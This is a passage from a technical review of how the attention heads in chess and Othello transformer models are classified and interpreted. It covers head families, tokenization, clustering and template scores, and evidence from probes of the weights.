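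Jenner and colleagues also tested their labels by changing the network. They used chess puzzles in which one side has a single winning move, the opponent replies, and the first side moves again. They set to zero the attention that carried information out of the square where this last move would end, but only in heads matching the piece that would make it. If a rook was due to land on h4, for example, they blocked information from h4 in the rook heads, except to the square the rook came from. In 60% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 18%. Doing the same in heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect.

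This is much stronger support than a visual match, because the label predicted which heads would matter. But Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles that a weaker network failed to solve, and they expect the same heads to perform many simpler functions unrelated to looking ahead.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied the same network but reused the existing labels instead of sorting the heads again. (One caption lists the knight heads as king heads, apparently by mistake.) The importance of individual heads varied with the type of puzzle. For example, the head with the largest effect in puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved mattered much less in other puzzles.

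*Fork around and find out*, a forum post about Maia-3, looks for a head behind one tactic, the knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. The post reports that the model's preference for the forking move appears abruptly after one attention layer, but warns that later experiments turned the idea of a "knight fork attention head" into "something stranger and more interesting".

### How the choice of token shapes the families

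The two catalogues differ largely because the models use different tokens. The same visible pattern can also mean different things in each model. In another example, *RePAIR* (Koller, Fürnkranz and Bertram, 2026) describes a model trained to fill in missing positions in a chess game, where each token is a whole board. The researchers noticed that attention alternated along the sequence and tentatively suggested that the heads may attend to one player in particular. A simpler explanation could be that each board's input includes a marker for the player to move.

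| Model | One token | What alternating attention separates |
|---|---|---|
| Davis and Sukthankar's chess model | A square named in a move | Start squares and end squares |
| Othello-GPT | A move | The two players, until someone passes |
| Koller and colleagues' model | A whole board | Boards with White to move and boards with Black to move |
| Monroe and Chalmers' model | A square on the board | Light squares and dark squares |

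The last row describes an actual head, which attends to squares of the same colour as the query square. In Othello models, where Hazineh and colleagues also used one token per move, a head that follows one player has a fine checkerboard map. In the chess models, each move takes two tokens, so the pattern with the same meaning, Big Checkers, has blocks twice as wide.

Some tokenizations would make averaged maps almost useless. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024) describes a model that reads game records one character at a time. The move e4 takes two tokens and Nf3 takes three, so after a few moves the same token position holds different parts of a move in different games. Averaging would blur the pattern of even a head that attended only to one player's moves.

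The choice of token may also change what the heads need to do. *Chessformer* argues that models reading moves seem to rebuild the entire board at every token, whereas a model with a token for each square can let each token specialise in its own square. A model that reads moves has to search the history for whatever affects the current board, so heads that sort the history by player or by type of square would be useful. A model with square tokens is given the board and can use its heads for relations between pieces.

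But the move-sequence model may have piece-movement heads too. A head that linked each square to squares a knight's move away would attend to different positions in the move sequence in every game, depending on when the players used those squares. Its averaged map could easily look Amorphous.

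## Othello models: heads that follow one player's moves

In Othello-GPT each move is a single token, so a head that follows one player attends to every second token. Nanda and colleagues described such heads in September 2023. These heads switch between odd and even positions from one query position to the next. A head that always followed Black would instead have vertical stripes in its attention pattern. Nanda and colleagues took the switching as further evidence that the model works out the board in terms of "mine" and "yours", not black and white.

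The team assigned five of the eight first-layer heads to a player. Heads 4 and 7 attend to "my" moves, and heads 1, 3 and 8 attend to "your" moves. The assignment came up in an experiment on one tile, A4. The team took 4,569 partial games that included a move to A4, swapped that move for another while keeping the game legal, and measured how each head's output affected the probe's reading of whether A4 was empty. They compared games where "I" had played A4 with games where "you" had, and explained the difference between the two sets by which player each head follows.

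### Four families and their offsets

A month later, Hazineh and colleagues sorted all 64 heads of their eight-layer model into four families, with a fifth category for the rest. They named the families from the point of view of the player about to move. Suppose White has just made move 6, so that move 6 is the query and Black moves next:

| Family | What the head attends to | Offsets | Keys from move 6 |
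|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Moves of the player about to move | 1, 3, 5, … | 5, 3, 1 (Black) |
| Theirs | Moves of the player who has just moved | 0, 2, 4, … | 6, 4, 2 (White) |
| Last | The latest move of one player | 0 or 1 | 6 or 5 |
| First | The first move of the game | Grows with each move | 1 |

Offset 0 is the query itself, which lies on the map's diagonal. As Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang explain in *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, their longer report on the same project, a mine head has an almost empty diagonal and a theirs head has a filled one. (The team has White moving first, which swaps the colours but not the offsets.)

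Other researchers use similar names for the opposite offsets. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a second-layer head that attends to "the opponent's moves" and gives the example of Black's move 14 attending to White's move 13. Hazineh and colleagues would call this offset of 1 "mine", because White moves next.

Nanda and colleagues' labels are uncertain in the same way. They count black discs as "mine" at odd timesteps. If the first move is timestep 0, Black is about to move then, which matches Hazineh and colleagues' labels. If the first move is timestep 1, Black has just moved, so the labels are reversed.

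Nanda and colleagues' first-layer results look like a mirror image of Hazineh and colleagues'. Nanda and colleagues found two mine heads and three yours heads, while Hazineh and colleagues, judging by their figures, had three mine heads and two theirs heads. Head 1 is a yours head in one account and a mine head in the other, and head 4 is the reverse. We would expect this if both teams had studied the same weights under opposite naming conventions. But Hazineh and colleagues describe training their own model, so the match may be a coincidence. Because naming conventions may differ between papers, it is safer to compare heads by their offsets than by their names.

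### The distribution by layer

Hazineh and colleagues reported the share of each family in each layer:

| Layer | Mine | Theirs | First | Last | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.50% | 25.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 37.50% |
| 2 | 24.99% | 49.98% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 25.03% |
| 3 | 49.98% | 49.99% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 86.95% | 12.50% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.55% |
| 5 | 62.27% | 25.00% | 0.00% | 12.50% | 0.23% |
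| 6 | 49.90% | 37.50% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 12.61% |
| 7 | 10.19% | 11.54% | 28.80% | 0.00% | 49.47% |
| 8 | 0.16% | 26.49% | 25.79% | 23.36% | 24.20% |

Each layer has eight heads, so the shares add up to the equivalent of about 26 mine heads, 19 theirs heads, 4 first heads, 3 last heads and 12 others. Mine and theirs heads together make up 70% of the model's heads. In the chess model, the matching family, Big Checkers, had 20 of 144 heads, or 14%.

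In early layers, the mine and theirs heads attend to all of one player's moves so far, while in later layers they attend only to that player's most recent moves. In the compact form with α and ρ, the later heads' ρ still alternates between odd and even offsets, but it also falls as the offset grows. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the model has largely finished computing the board state by layer 5, so the full history is less useful in later layers. Their results fit this explanation. Probe accuracy had nearly levelled off by layer 5, and edits to the residual stream changed the model's predictions most in the middle layers and hardly at all in the last two.

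Chiu and colleagues extended this idea to the last heads. They suggested that by the later layers, the most recent positions hold the finished board, and last heads collect it from there. Some last heads attend to offset 0 and others to offset 1, which might supply the two players' sides of the board. They were unsure about first heads, but mentioned that a head may attend to the first token when it isn't contributing anything. Elsewhere they said that neither first nor last heads do much to process information for the prediction, which is hard to reconcile with last heads collecting the board. They didn't test these ideas by removing any of the heads.

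A narrow mine head can be hard to distinguish from a last head. If a head puts 60% of its attention at offset 1, 30% at offset 3 and 10% at offset 5, it attends only to one player's moves, and mostly to that player's latest move. Either label would be reasonable, so the choice depends on the labeling rule.

### What the fractions mean

That rule is hard to find. The published maps of all 64 heads come from one sample game. If each head had a single label, the percentages for a layer of eight heads would be multiples of 12.5%, but the figures for layers 7 and 8 are far from such multiples.

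Chiu and colleagues chart the same families as a count "across Entire Synthetic Othello Dataset", which is the best clue to what the table measures. Most likely, a program labelled every head separately in every game, and the table gives each family's share of all those labels. Neither account gives the amount of attention a head had to place on one player's moves to qualify.

If this explanation is right, the fractions show how often heads changed label. Seven mine heads would make up 87.5% of layer 4, and the actual figure is 86.95%. If one head accounts for the whole shortfall, it lost its label in about 4% of games. The labels in layer 3 are even steadier. In layer 7, the mine and theirs shares are each less than one full head, so at least one head in each family must have changed label in some games. A map from one sample game is therefore a much better guide to the early layers than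 to the last two.

The text also differs from the table in describing layers 1 to 4 as containing only mine and theirs heads. The table lists 37.5% of layer 1 (three heads) and 25% of layer 2 (two heads) as "other". Hazineh and colleagues may have meant only that layers 1 to 4 have no first or last heads, which is true. Nanda and colleagues also left three of the eight first-layer heads unassigned.

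The text and the table also do not match for the first head in layer 6. The text gives it as an example of a "first head", but in the table such heads make up only 0.01% of layer 6, so this one can have had that label in fewer than one game in a thousand. The sample game may have been unusual, or the labelling rule may have been stricter than a judgment by eye.

### Mine and theirs heads in one layer

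The same alternation appears in a one-layer model with eight heads. Chiu and colleagues report that all eight alternate in a sample game, with head 3 following "mine" moves and head 4 following "theirs". The shorter paper shows what seem to be the same two maps but labels them as heads from the eight-layer model, so one of the captions is probably wrong. But it also has a separate figure of the one-layer model's heads, where it reports both kinds.

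A first layer has reason to learn this pattern because it helps link each tile to the player who moved there. Apart from some rescaling, a first-layer head's value for a move to C4 is the sum of fixed contributions from the tile and the position. The tile's contribution is the same whichever player made the move, so if the head attends equally to all moves, its output can show that someone played C4 but not which player did. If it gives one player's moves more weight, the size of the C4 contribution also shows who played there.

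A head could separate the players by giving one player's moves twice as much weight as the other's, without excluding either player completely. This may help explain why Hazineh and colleagues' smallest model, with one layer and one head, still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, even though one head can't be both a mine head and a theirs head. They published no map of that head, so this is a guess.

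Mine and theirs heads are also weak evidence that a model uses a board. In the one-layer models, a linear probe could read much of the board, but editing the residual stream to match another board didn't produce the predictions for that board. Chiu and colleagues think this is probably because the only layer to edit in a one-layer model is the final one, after the heads and the MLP have finished. They also suggest that such a model may succeed by memorising, without using a board.

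### A number for alternation

A later forum post, based on a bachelor's thesis about Othello-GPT, replaced the visual labels with a number: a head's average attention at even distances minus its average attention at odd distances. One way to calculate this is to add up the weights at even offsets in each row, subtract the weights at odd offsets, and average over the rows:

D = average over i of [A(i, i) − A(i, i − 1) + A(i, i − 2) − …]

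A perfect theirs head scores +1, and a perfect mine head scores close to −1 because the first row contains only offset 0 and always adds +1. The alternating head worked out earlier, with ρ = 2 at even offsets, has 88% of its weight at even offsets in row six and 12% at odd ones, so that row scores 0.76. Counting offsets from the move the model is predicting, instead of the move just played, increases them all by one and reverses the signs.

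By this measure, the post reports, most heads follow mine or theirs, in agreement with Hazineh and colleagues. The score also preserves differences in strength that a label discards. But it can't identify all four families by itself:

| Head | D over 59 rows |
|---|---|
| Theirs | 1.00 |
| Last, offset 0 | 1.00 |
| Mine | About −0.97 |
| Last, offset 1 | About −0.97 |
| First | About 0.02 |
| Black's moves from every query position | About 0.02 |
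| All earlier tokens equally | About 0.05 |

The score can't separate a last head from a mine or theirs head, because a last head is an extreme case of one. First heads score near zero because the first token is at an even offset in odd rows and an odd offset in even rows, so its contributions cancel. The contributions of a head that always followed Black would also cancel, even though the head depends strongly on the player. Looking at individual rows or offsets would distinguish these cases.

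### Player or parity

The score is also limited because it measures only whether an offset is odd or even (its parity). In a game without passes, such as chess, parity determines whether two moves belong to the same player, so the game records can't distinguish a head that tracks the player from one that tracks position in the move sequence. Othello records can, because players sometimes have to pass.

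Li and colleagues' model receives no token for a pass. Suppose Black makes move 41, White has to pass, Black makes move 42 and White makes move 43. From move 43, the two possible kinds of theirs head attend to different keys:

| Key position | 38 | 39 | 40 | 41 | 42 | 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | White | Black | White | Black | Black | White |
| Offset from 43 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
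| Tracks the player | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Tracks parity | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The heads match on moves made since the pass and differ on every earlier move. After a second pass, they match again on moves made before both passes.

The definitions also fail at move 41 itself. White can't move, so Black is both the player who has just moved and the player about to move. Both "mine" and "theirs" then refer to Black's moves.

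First-layer heads can't track the player through a pass. From move 43, the relative weight such a head gives to moves 40 and 41 depends only on the three tokens and their positions. Another game could have the same tokens in those positions but no pass. A "theirs" head would need to attend to move 41 in that game but to move 40 in the game with the pass. Its relative weighting of the two moves is the same in both games, so it can't get both right. Whether White had to pass depends on the whole board, which the model hasn't yet computed. The labels "mine" and "theirs" are therefore only approximate for Nanda and colleagues' five heads and for every head in a one-layer model.

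Heads in later layers could do better, because earlier layers might mark each move with its player. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* offers some evidence about this. It breaks a model's internal vectors into sums of simpler components called features, then calculates how much each pair of features contributes to an attention score. For the second-layer head that attended from move 14 to move 13, the largest contributions came from the position vectors and from first-layer features indicating a white move at 13 and a black move at 14. The paper concludes that position and colour together produce the pattern.

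This shows that the head uses more than the original position vectors. But the colour features may still depend on whether a move's position is odd or even, since that alone determines the move's colour in any game without a pass. Settling this would require checking whether, after a pass, the features follow the player or the position.

Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, came closest to separating the two. He pointed out that passes are rare in human games but occur now and then in random ones, so tracking the turn explicitly would be useful to a model. His linear probes read the next player's colour from his own eight-layer model with more than 99% accuracy. When he pushed the residual stream towards "black to play" after layer 1, the predictions changed from White's moves to nearly the right set for Black, with two illegal moves added. The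 middle layers recomputed the board representation to match the new turn, though imperfectly.

These results show that the model represents something like the turn and uses it, but they don't show whether that representation follows parity. If fewer than 1% of positions come after a pass that upsets the alternation, parity alone would identify the next player more than 99% of the time. Baldwin also describes a vocabulary with a token for passing. If that token appeared at every pass, the players would alternate perfectly and parity would always identify the next player. Baldwin didn't examine attention heads.

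Nanda and colleagues' board probe could provide indirect evidence, because its labels also depend on odd and even timesteps. If the model stores the board by player, these labels would be wrong for every occupied tile after one pass, or about 50 of the 64 tiles late in a game. The best probe's total error was 0.4%, so in that case at most about 0.5% of the tested positions could come after an odd number of passes. If the true share was higher, the model must store at least part of the board by parity. Nanda and colleagues didn't report how often passes occurred.

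Li and colleagues' model seems to represent whose turn it is. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes on its residual stream after layer 5. The probes could distinguish legal moves from several kinds of illegal ones, including moves that would have been legal for the other player. The total probability the model assigned to illegal moves stayed low but reached 7.1% by move 58. Passes are most common near the end of a game, so mistakes about the turn may contribute to this rise, but Cao and colleagues didn't compare games with and without passes.

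No published study seems to have tested whether mine and theirs heads track the player or parity. The forum post's finding that attention hardly varies between games suggests that they track parity, but an average over whole games could hide a change after a late pass. A direct test would use games with exactly one pass, take only query positions after the pass, and calculate the even-minus-odd score separately for keys before and after it. The two scores would have the same sign if the head tracks parity and opposite signs if it tracks the player.

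## Sorting heads by scores and clustering

Two people who sort the same attention maps by eye can get different counts, and nobody can look through the millions of maps that a large language model produces. Researchers have therefore written programs to sort them. Some measure how well a head fits a chosen pattern, some group heads with similar maps, and others label a head by which predictions get worse when it is removed. Almost all of this work is on language models, and parts of it would fail on chess or Othello games.

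### Template scores

A template score is the average attention a head puts on a chosen target. To find previous-token heads, a researcher runs the model on many inputs, averages each head's attention weight at offset 1, and keeps the heads above a threshold. The even-minus-odd score for Othello heads is similar, but its target is half of the offsets.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, scored heads on six templates:

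| Template | Target |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | The token at offset 1 |
| First-token | The first token of the sequence |
| Self | The query token itself |
| Local | The tokens at offsets 2 to 5, averaged |
| Duplicate-token | An earlier copy of the query token |
| Induction | The token right after that earlier copy |

The top four targets depend only on position, so a researcher could calculate those scores from an averaged map. The other two depend on which tokens appear. The earlier copy of a token may be five tokens back in one input and ninety back in another, so the program has to score each map separately and then average the scores.

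Each head gets the label of its highest score if that score is at least 30 times a baseline. Otherwise, it stays unlabelled.

### Induction heads

The induction template comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads (2022)*, which defines an induction head by two properties, both measured on a repeated sequence of random tokens. First, the head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching). Second, it raises the probability of that token coming next. In the sequence A B … A, for example, an induction head at the second A attends to B and makes B more likely to come next.

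Prefix matching is a property of the QK circuit, so attention maps are enough to measure it. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning (2024)* gives a typical procedure. The researchers drew 50 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeated the sequence four times. They averaged each head's attention from every token to the tokens that had followed its earlier copies, then averaged the results over five such sequences. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or higher, and the highest score was 0.98.

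When the repeated sequence is 50 tokens long, the token after the current token's previous occurrence is always 49 positions back. This procedure would therefore also give a high score to a head that attended 49 tokens back regardless of content. Repeating sequences of different lengths would expose such a head.

The second property, copying, depends on the OV circuit, so *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory (2024)* uses two scores. The first measures how closely the head's attention matches an ideal induction map. The second, calculated from the weights, measures whether the head raises the logit of the token it attends to. An ideal head gets 1 on both. The Llama researchers used only prefix matching, reasoning that many less relevant heads also copy.

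Scores can also change with the input. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models (2026)* measured prefix matching in SpiritLM, a model that reads both text and speech tokens. Mostly the same heads stood out on random text, random speech and a mixture of the two, but their scores varied. More broadly, a head's behaviour on general data can look quite different from its behaviour on a specific dataset, according to an introduction to HeadVis, a tool for inspecting heads that Anthropic researchers published on the Transformer Circuits Thread.

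In Othello, players can use each tile only once, so no token repeats, and the induction and duplicate-token templates have no earlier occurrence to match. Squares repeat in chess, but copying the token that followed a square's earlier occurrence would often give a bad prediction. Suppose a white knight moves from g1 to f3 and Black replies with a move from b8, so the token after f3 is b8. When the knight later leaves f3, an induction head would promote b8, which the knight can't reach.

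### What a 30-fold score means

Xu calls the score selectivity and prints this formula for it:

selectivity = attention on the target ÷ [1 ÷ (T − k)]

Here T is the number of tokens in the context and k is the number of target positions. The term in brackets is the weight each remaining token would get if the head spread all its attention evenly over them. A target can receive at most all of a head's attention, so with one target position the selectivity can't exceed T − 1. The limit is 255 for Xu's test sequences, which had 256 tokens. In a 20-token map like those of the chess model, the limit is 19, so even a perfect previous-token head would fail the 30-fold threshold.

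But Xu reports values far above 255, which the printed formula can't produce. The strongest previous-token heads in three models have selectivities of 23,634, 27,776 and 81,792, and one in a fourth model reaches 98 million. The program most likely divided by the average weight that each head actually gave to other tokens. One of Xu's tables lists a measured baseline like this, and Xu also mentions baseline weights too small for 16-bit numbers to represent, whereas 1/255 is large enough to represent.

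With a measured baseline, a head that puts a fraction a of its attention on one target has a selectivity of about (T − 1) × a ÷ (1 − a), which has no upper limit. On this reading, a head with a selectivity of 23,634 puts about 98.9% of its attention on the previous token, and one with a selectivity of 81,792 puts about 99.7% there. The two heads put nearly the same share of attention on the previous token, though one score is more than three times the other.

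The attention a head needs to pass the threshold depends on the length of the row:

| Tokens available | Needed under the printed formula | Needed with a measured baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Impossible | 61% |
| 60 | 51% | 34% |
| 256 | 12% | 11% |

A researcher who applied the 30-fold rule to a short game would therefore be much stricter than Xu was. A plain share of attention, such as the 0.3 used for Llama, is easier to apply across models.

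### Heads without a template

Xu tested the templates on a model trained on web text with the GPT-2 small design, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, like the chess model. Xu ranked the heads by how much their outputs varied across inputs, then labelled the top 30. Of these, 14 were self heads, 9 previous-token heads and 5 induction heads. The other two had selectivities of only 11 to 13.

After similar results in two other models, Xu concluded that about 17–19% of a model's heads do identifiable specialised work. This figure depends heavily on the cutoff, since the top 30 heads are 21% of the model's 144 and the share could not have been higher than that. Xu also reports that 29 of this model's heads (20.1%) pass the first-token template, none of which are in the top 30. At least 57 heads, or 40% of the model, therefore fit one of the six templates.

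Some labels also changed with the query position. When Xu measured attention from five positions instead of one, 11 of the 14 self heads and seven of the nine previous-token heads kept their labels.

The larger problem for game models is that a program can only find patterns on its list. A "mine" head that attends evenly to one player's moves gives each of 30 tokens a weight of about 0.03 in row 60, so its selectivity for any single token is about 2. The six templates would therefore miss most of the early "mine" and "theirs" heads in Hazineh and colleagues' Othello model.

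A high score doesn't show that the model needs the head either. In a companion paper, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure (Xu, 2026)*, the model had to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to" with the right name, Mary. An obvious template for this task is attention to the right name. Xu overwrote the outputs of the five heads that best fitted this template in the language model Pythia 1B, and accuracy rose by 7 percentage points. Overwriting random heads from the same layers raised accuracy by 2.7 points on average, with wide variation, so the improvement may be noise, but the model clearly didn't depend on those five heads. Overwriting the previous-token heads cut accuracy from 90% to about 8%.

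### From five families to clusters

Clustering programs don't need a list of patterns. Their history starts with BERT, a Google language model from 2018 that reads a whole text at once, without a causal mask. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT (2019)* sorted BERT's maps into five families:

- Vertical maps have stripes at the special markers that BERT adds at the start of a text and between its parts.
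- Diagonal maps show attention to the previous or next token.
- Vertical-and-diagonal maps have both features.
- Block maps show attention within each of two sentences.
- Heterogeneous maps are all the rest.

The researchers chose the families by eye, then trained a classifier to label individual maps. The scheme covers every map only because its last family, "heterogeneous", is a catch-all whose maps need not have anything in common.

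*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning (2020)* applied the scheme to the 144 heads of a smaller BERT and treated the heterogeneous share as an upper limit on how much attention could reflect non-trivial linguistic information. It also found that the labels depend on the measurement. When the measurement included the size of the vectors that a head moves as well as its attention weights, the special markers counted for less and some vertical-and-diagonal maps became plain diagonal ones.

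Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, used a program to group the attention heads of BERT-large into families. The model has 24 layers of 16 heads each.

1. They ran the model on 1,000 samples from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset.
2. They described each head with 21 numbers: its average attention to the query token itself, to each of four special tokens (the two markers, commas and full stops), and to tokens in each of 16 distance bands.
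3. They sorted the 384 heads with K-means, an algorithm that places a set number of centres, assigns every head to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its heads, and repeats until nothing changes.

A two-dimensional plot of the heads showed four groups, so the number of cluster centres was set to four. The four clusters differed greatly in importance. With all heads in place, the model answered 82.85% of the SQuAD questions correctly.

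| Cluster | Heads | Where most attention goes | Accuracy without the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 | Distant tokens | 79.92% |
| Diagonal | 102 | Nearby tokens | 4.59% |
| Dense and vertical | 131 | Distant and special tokens | 73.33% |
| Vertical | 51 | Special tokens | 81.42% |

(The published shares add up to only 98.99%. The diagonal share, 25.56%, doesn't correspond to a whole number of heads, but 26.56% is exactly 102 heads and completes the total, so the original figure is probably a misprint.)

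The dense and diagonal clusters are almost the same size, so the number of heads removed can't explain why removing one cluster was so much worse than removing the other. The clusters therefore reflect a real difference in how much the model depends on each cluster's heads, even though the program grouped them using only attention.

Guan and colleagues also checked whether the clusters were stable. They repeated the clustering ten times, each time on a random half of the data. In four versions of BERT-large, between 94.37% and 96.26% of the heads stayed in the same cluster in every run. Clusterings with three or five groups were stable too, but the researchers rejected those because they couldn't interpret the results, so they still chose four groups partly by visual inspection. Stability shows that the program divides the heads in the same places each time, which it could do even without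 gaps between the groups.

### Features that hide a pattern

The choice of features limits what clustering can find, much as a list of templates does. In a 60-move Othello game, each of the 16 distance bands would cover about four offsets, two odd and two even. Mine and theirs heads would then have nearly the same 21 feature values, apart from their attention to the query token, so K-means could easily put them in one cluster. Separate features for odd and even offsets would avoid this.

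Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, kept every offset separate. For 1,800 short texts, they summed each head's attention at each relative position and divided by the number of times that position was available. This method works for texts of different lengths, which would blur an ordinary averaged map. They found that BERT's early layers attend mostly backwards and its later layers mostly forwards. In terms of the compact form, the method keeps the offset preferences ρ but loses the position preferences α. A head that always attended to Black's moves would therefore have a nearly flat profile, just as its even-minus-odd score is close to zero.

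### Learning from individual maps

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, trained a network, AP-MAE, to reconstruct attention maps without templates or hand-picked features. The maps came from StarCoder2, a family of models that write computer code. The team treated each map as a 256 × 256 image, covered half of it, and had the network fill in the missing parts. To do this well, the network has to learn which shapes tend to occur in attention maps. A few tokens receive most of the weight in a typical map, and the reconstructions failed unless the team first put the weights on a logarithmic scale.

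After training on 72 million maps, the network could summarise any map as a list of 512 numbers. The team collected about 110,000 maps from each head, across ten kinds of task in Java code and one test with random tokens, then clustered each head's maps separately. This gives the number of patterns each head has, instead of assigning the head to a single family.

Most heads in the smallest, 3-billion-parameter model had only a few clusters. Many heads in the 7-billion-parameter model varied widely, especially in later layers. The largest model had more highly varied heads than the smallest but fewer than the 7-billion-parameter model. Some maps combined vertical stripes with strong attention near the diagonal, which suggests that one head can have several behaviours at once. Others had square structures that Katzy and colleagues could not match to any documented pattern. They concluded that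 existing taxonomies are too coarse.

One cluster contained maps whose diagonal lines were at different distances from the main diagonal. Averaging these maps would have blurred the lines together. The squares did not appear on random tokens, so a researcher who tested heads only on random sequences, as when computing induction scores, would probably have missed them.

However, the method doesn't produce a catalogue. Because the team clustered each head separately, cluster 3 in one head has no connection to cluster 3 in another. Similar squares at different scales also landed in different clusters, which the team attributes to a network that learns whole images instead of their parts. A person still has to look at the clusters and name them.

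But the clusters contain information that would be lost if each head had only one label. A second program used the cluster of each head's map on a given input to classify StarCoder2's prediction as right or wrong, with 55–70% accuracy depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Labels from behaviour

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, named most heads by their effect on the model's predictions. Their model had two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. They replaced one head's output with its average, ran the model on 100,000 text samples, and collected the 1,000 tokens whose predictions suffered most. A program then compared each of these tokens with four kinds of pattern, in this order:

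1. An induction pattern repeats a sequence from earlier in the text.
2. A bracket pattern closes something opened earlier, such as a parenthesis, a quotation or "neither … nor".
3. A skip n-gram is a common phrase with a gap in it, such as "prevent … from".
4. An n-gram is a common run of adjacent tokens.

The token counted towards the first pattern it matched, and the head took its name from the pattern with the most tokens. All 16 heads got a label:

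| Label | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | 0 |
| Current-token | 1 | 0 |
| Induction | 0 | 2 |
| Bracket-matching | 1 | 2 |
| Other n-grams and skip n-grams | 4 | 4 |

Some labels are better supported than others. Bracket patterns explained 98% of the affected tokens for one second-layer head, but only 43.2% for another and 23.4% for the first-layer head. Manual inspection showed that the program had missed many bracket-like examples for the first-layer head. The order of the tests also matters, since a bracket pair is a special case of a skip n-gram and would count as one if the program checked skip n-grams first. The n-gram test is also loose, because it accepts any run of tokens from the most-attended token to the predicted one that occurs at least twice among the affected examples.

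Some labels weren't based on behaviour alone. An earlier study had already used attention scores to identify the previous-token and induction heads, and Wang and colleagues classified the current-token head separately because it attends almost entirely to the query token. They say they don't fully understand what that head does.

But templates would miss some differences that showed up in the heads' effects on predictions. Both induction heads would pass the same template, yet one mattered more for repeated punctuation and special characters, which are common in code. Wang and colleagues also tracked the complexity of each head's weights throughout training, using a measure from statistical learning theory. When they clustered the resulting curves, the groups matched the head types. This supports the labels, although the method requires saved copies of the model from many stages of training.

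### One label for a mixed head

| Method | What a researcher must supply | What stays unlabelled | A head with two patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template scores | Targets and a threshold | Heads that fit no template | Gets the label with the higher score |
| Distance clustering | Features and a number of clusters | Nothing | Joins the nearest cluster |
| AP-MAE | Millions of maps, and names for the clusters | Every cluster, until someone names it | Can have several clusters |
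| Behaviour | Text and a list of token patterns | Affected tokens that match no pattern | Gets the label with more tokens |

A forced label can hide the role a researcher is looking for. In Pythia 410M, a smaller relative of Pythia 1B, Xu found a head with a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction. Its label is "first-token", but removing it alone halved the model's accuracy on the induction test. Xu therefore ignored the top label and collected every head with an induction selectivity of at least 50. Removing all 11 of these heads reduced accuracy from 3.7% to zero.

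Similarly, the label "bracket-matching" covers only 43.2% of the affected tokens for the second-layer head in Wang and colleagues' model. Skip n-grams account for another 32.6%, many of them in abbreviations such as "N.A.S.A." Publishing all the scores or percentages would preserve this information with almost no extra effort.

K-means can sometimes put heads that mix patterns in their own cluster, such as BERT-large's biggest cluster, which is dense and vertical. But Guan and colleagues averaged each head's features over all 1,000 samples before clustering, so a head that was dense on half of the texts and vertical on the rest would look the same as one that was both on every text. Clustering maps from individual games could show whether Davis and Sukthankar's polysemantic chess head switches between patterns or always combines them. Its maps should form two clusters if it switches and only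 one if it combines them.

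## What the Othello heads carry: evidence from the weights

An attention map can show that a head attends to the previous move, but not whether the head copies that move's tile, its disc colour or almost nothing. The head's value and output weights determine what it copies. In Othello models, researchers can interpret these weights with linear probes, because each probe gives a direction in the residual stream with a known meaning, such as "B3 is empty".

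### From attention to contribution

Let d be the probe direction for "B3 is empty". The amount a head adds along d at position i, using information from position j, is

contribution(i, j) = A(i, j) × (d · OVxⱼ)

The attention weight A(i, j) comes from the map. The term in brackets, the value part, depends on the OV circuit and the residual stream at position j. If the attention weight is 0.5 and the value part is −4, the head moves the stream by −2 along d, which counts as evidence that B3 is occupied. If the value part is 0, even an attention weight of 1 leaves the probe's reading of B3 unchanged.

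Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can split a probe's reading into contributions from each head, then split each head's contribution by key position.

### Which tiles are occupied

An Othello disc can change colour but never leaves the board, so a tile is occupied from the moment its token appears. A model can find the empty tiles by collecting the tokens so far, without tracking flips.

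Nanda and colleagues tested whether the first-layer heads of Li and colleagues' Othello-GPT carry the information that a played tile is no longer empty. For each of the 60 playable tiles, they passed the token's vector through the heads' value and output weights and compared the result with the probe direction for "this tile is empty". The average cosine similarity was −0.862, where −1 means exactly opposite. For two random directions in a space this large, it would usually be within about 0.1 of zero. A head that attends to a move to A4 therefore adds strong evidence that A4 isn't empty. Accuracy at telling empty tiles from occupied ones rose from 76.8% before the first-layer heads to 98.9% immediately after them.

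The model also uses this information. Pushing the residual stream towards "empty" for an occupied tile made the predictions nearly match the altered board, with 0.02 errors per case compared with 2.73 without the edit.

These results don't show which head supplies which move. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, an informal research note, traces this for the same model, using the same probes. Its author began with a game in which B3 was the 30th move:

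1. At move 30, the token itself provides the information. An MLP neuron that responds only to B3 adds to the signal, and the heads contribute little.
2. At move 31, most of the attention layer's evidence that B3 is occupied comes from the third head.
3. Most of that head's contribution comes from position 30.
4. The head's attention weight is high at the previous move, and its value part spikes at the position where B3's token appears.

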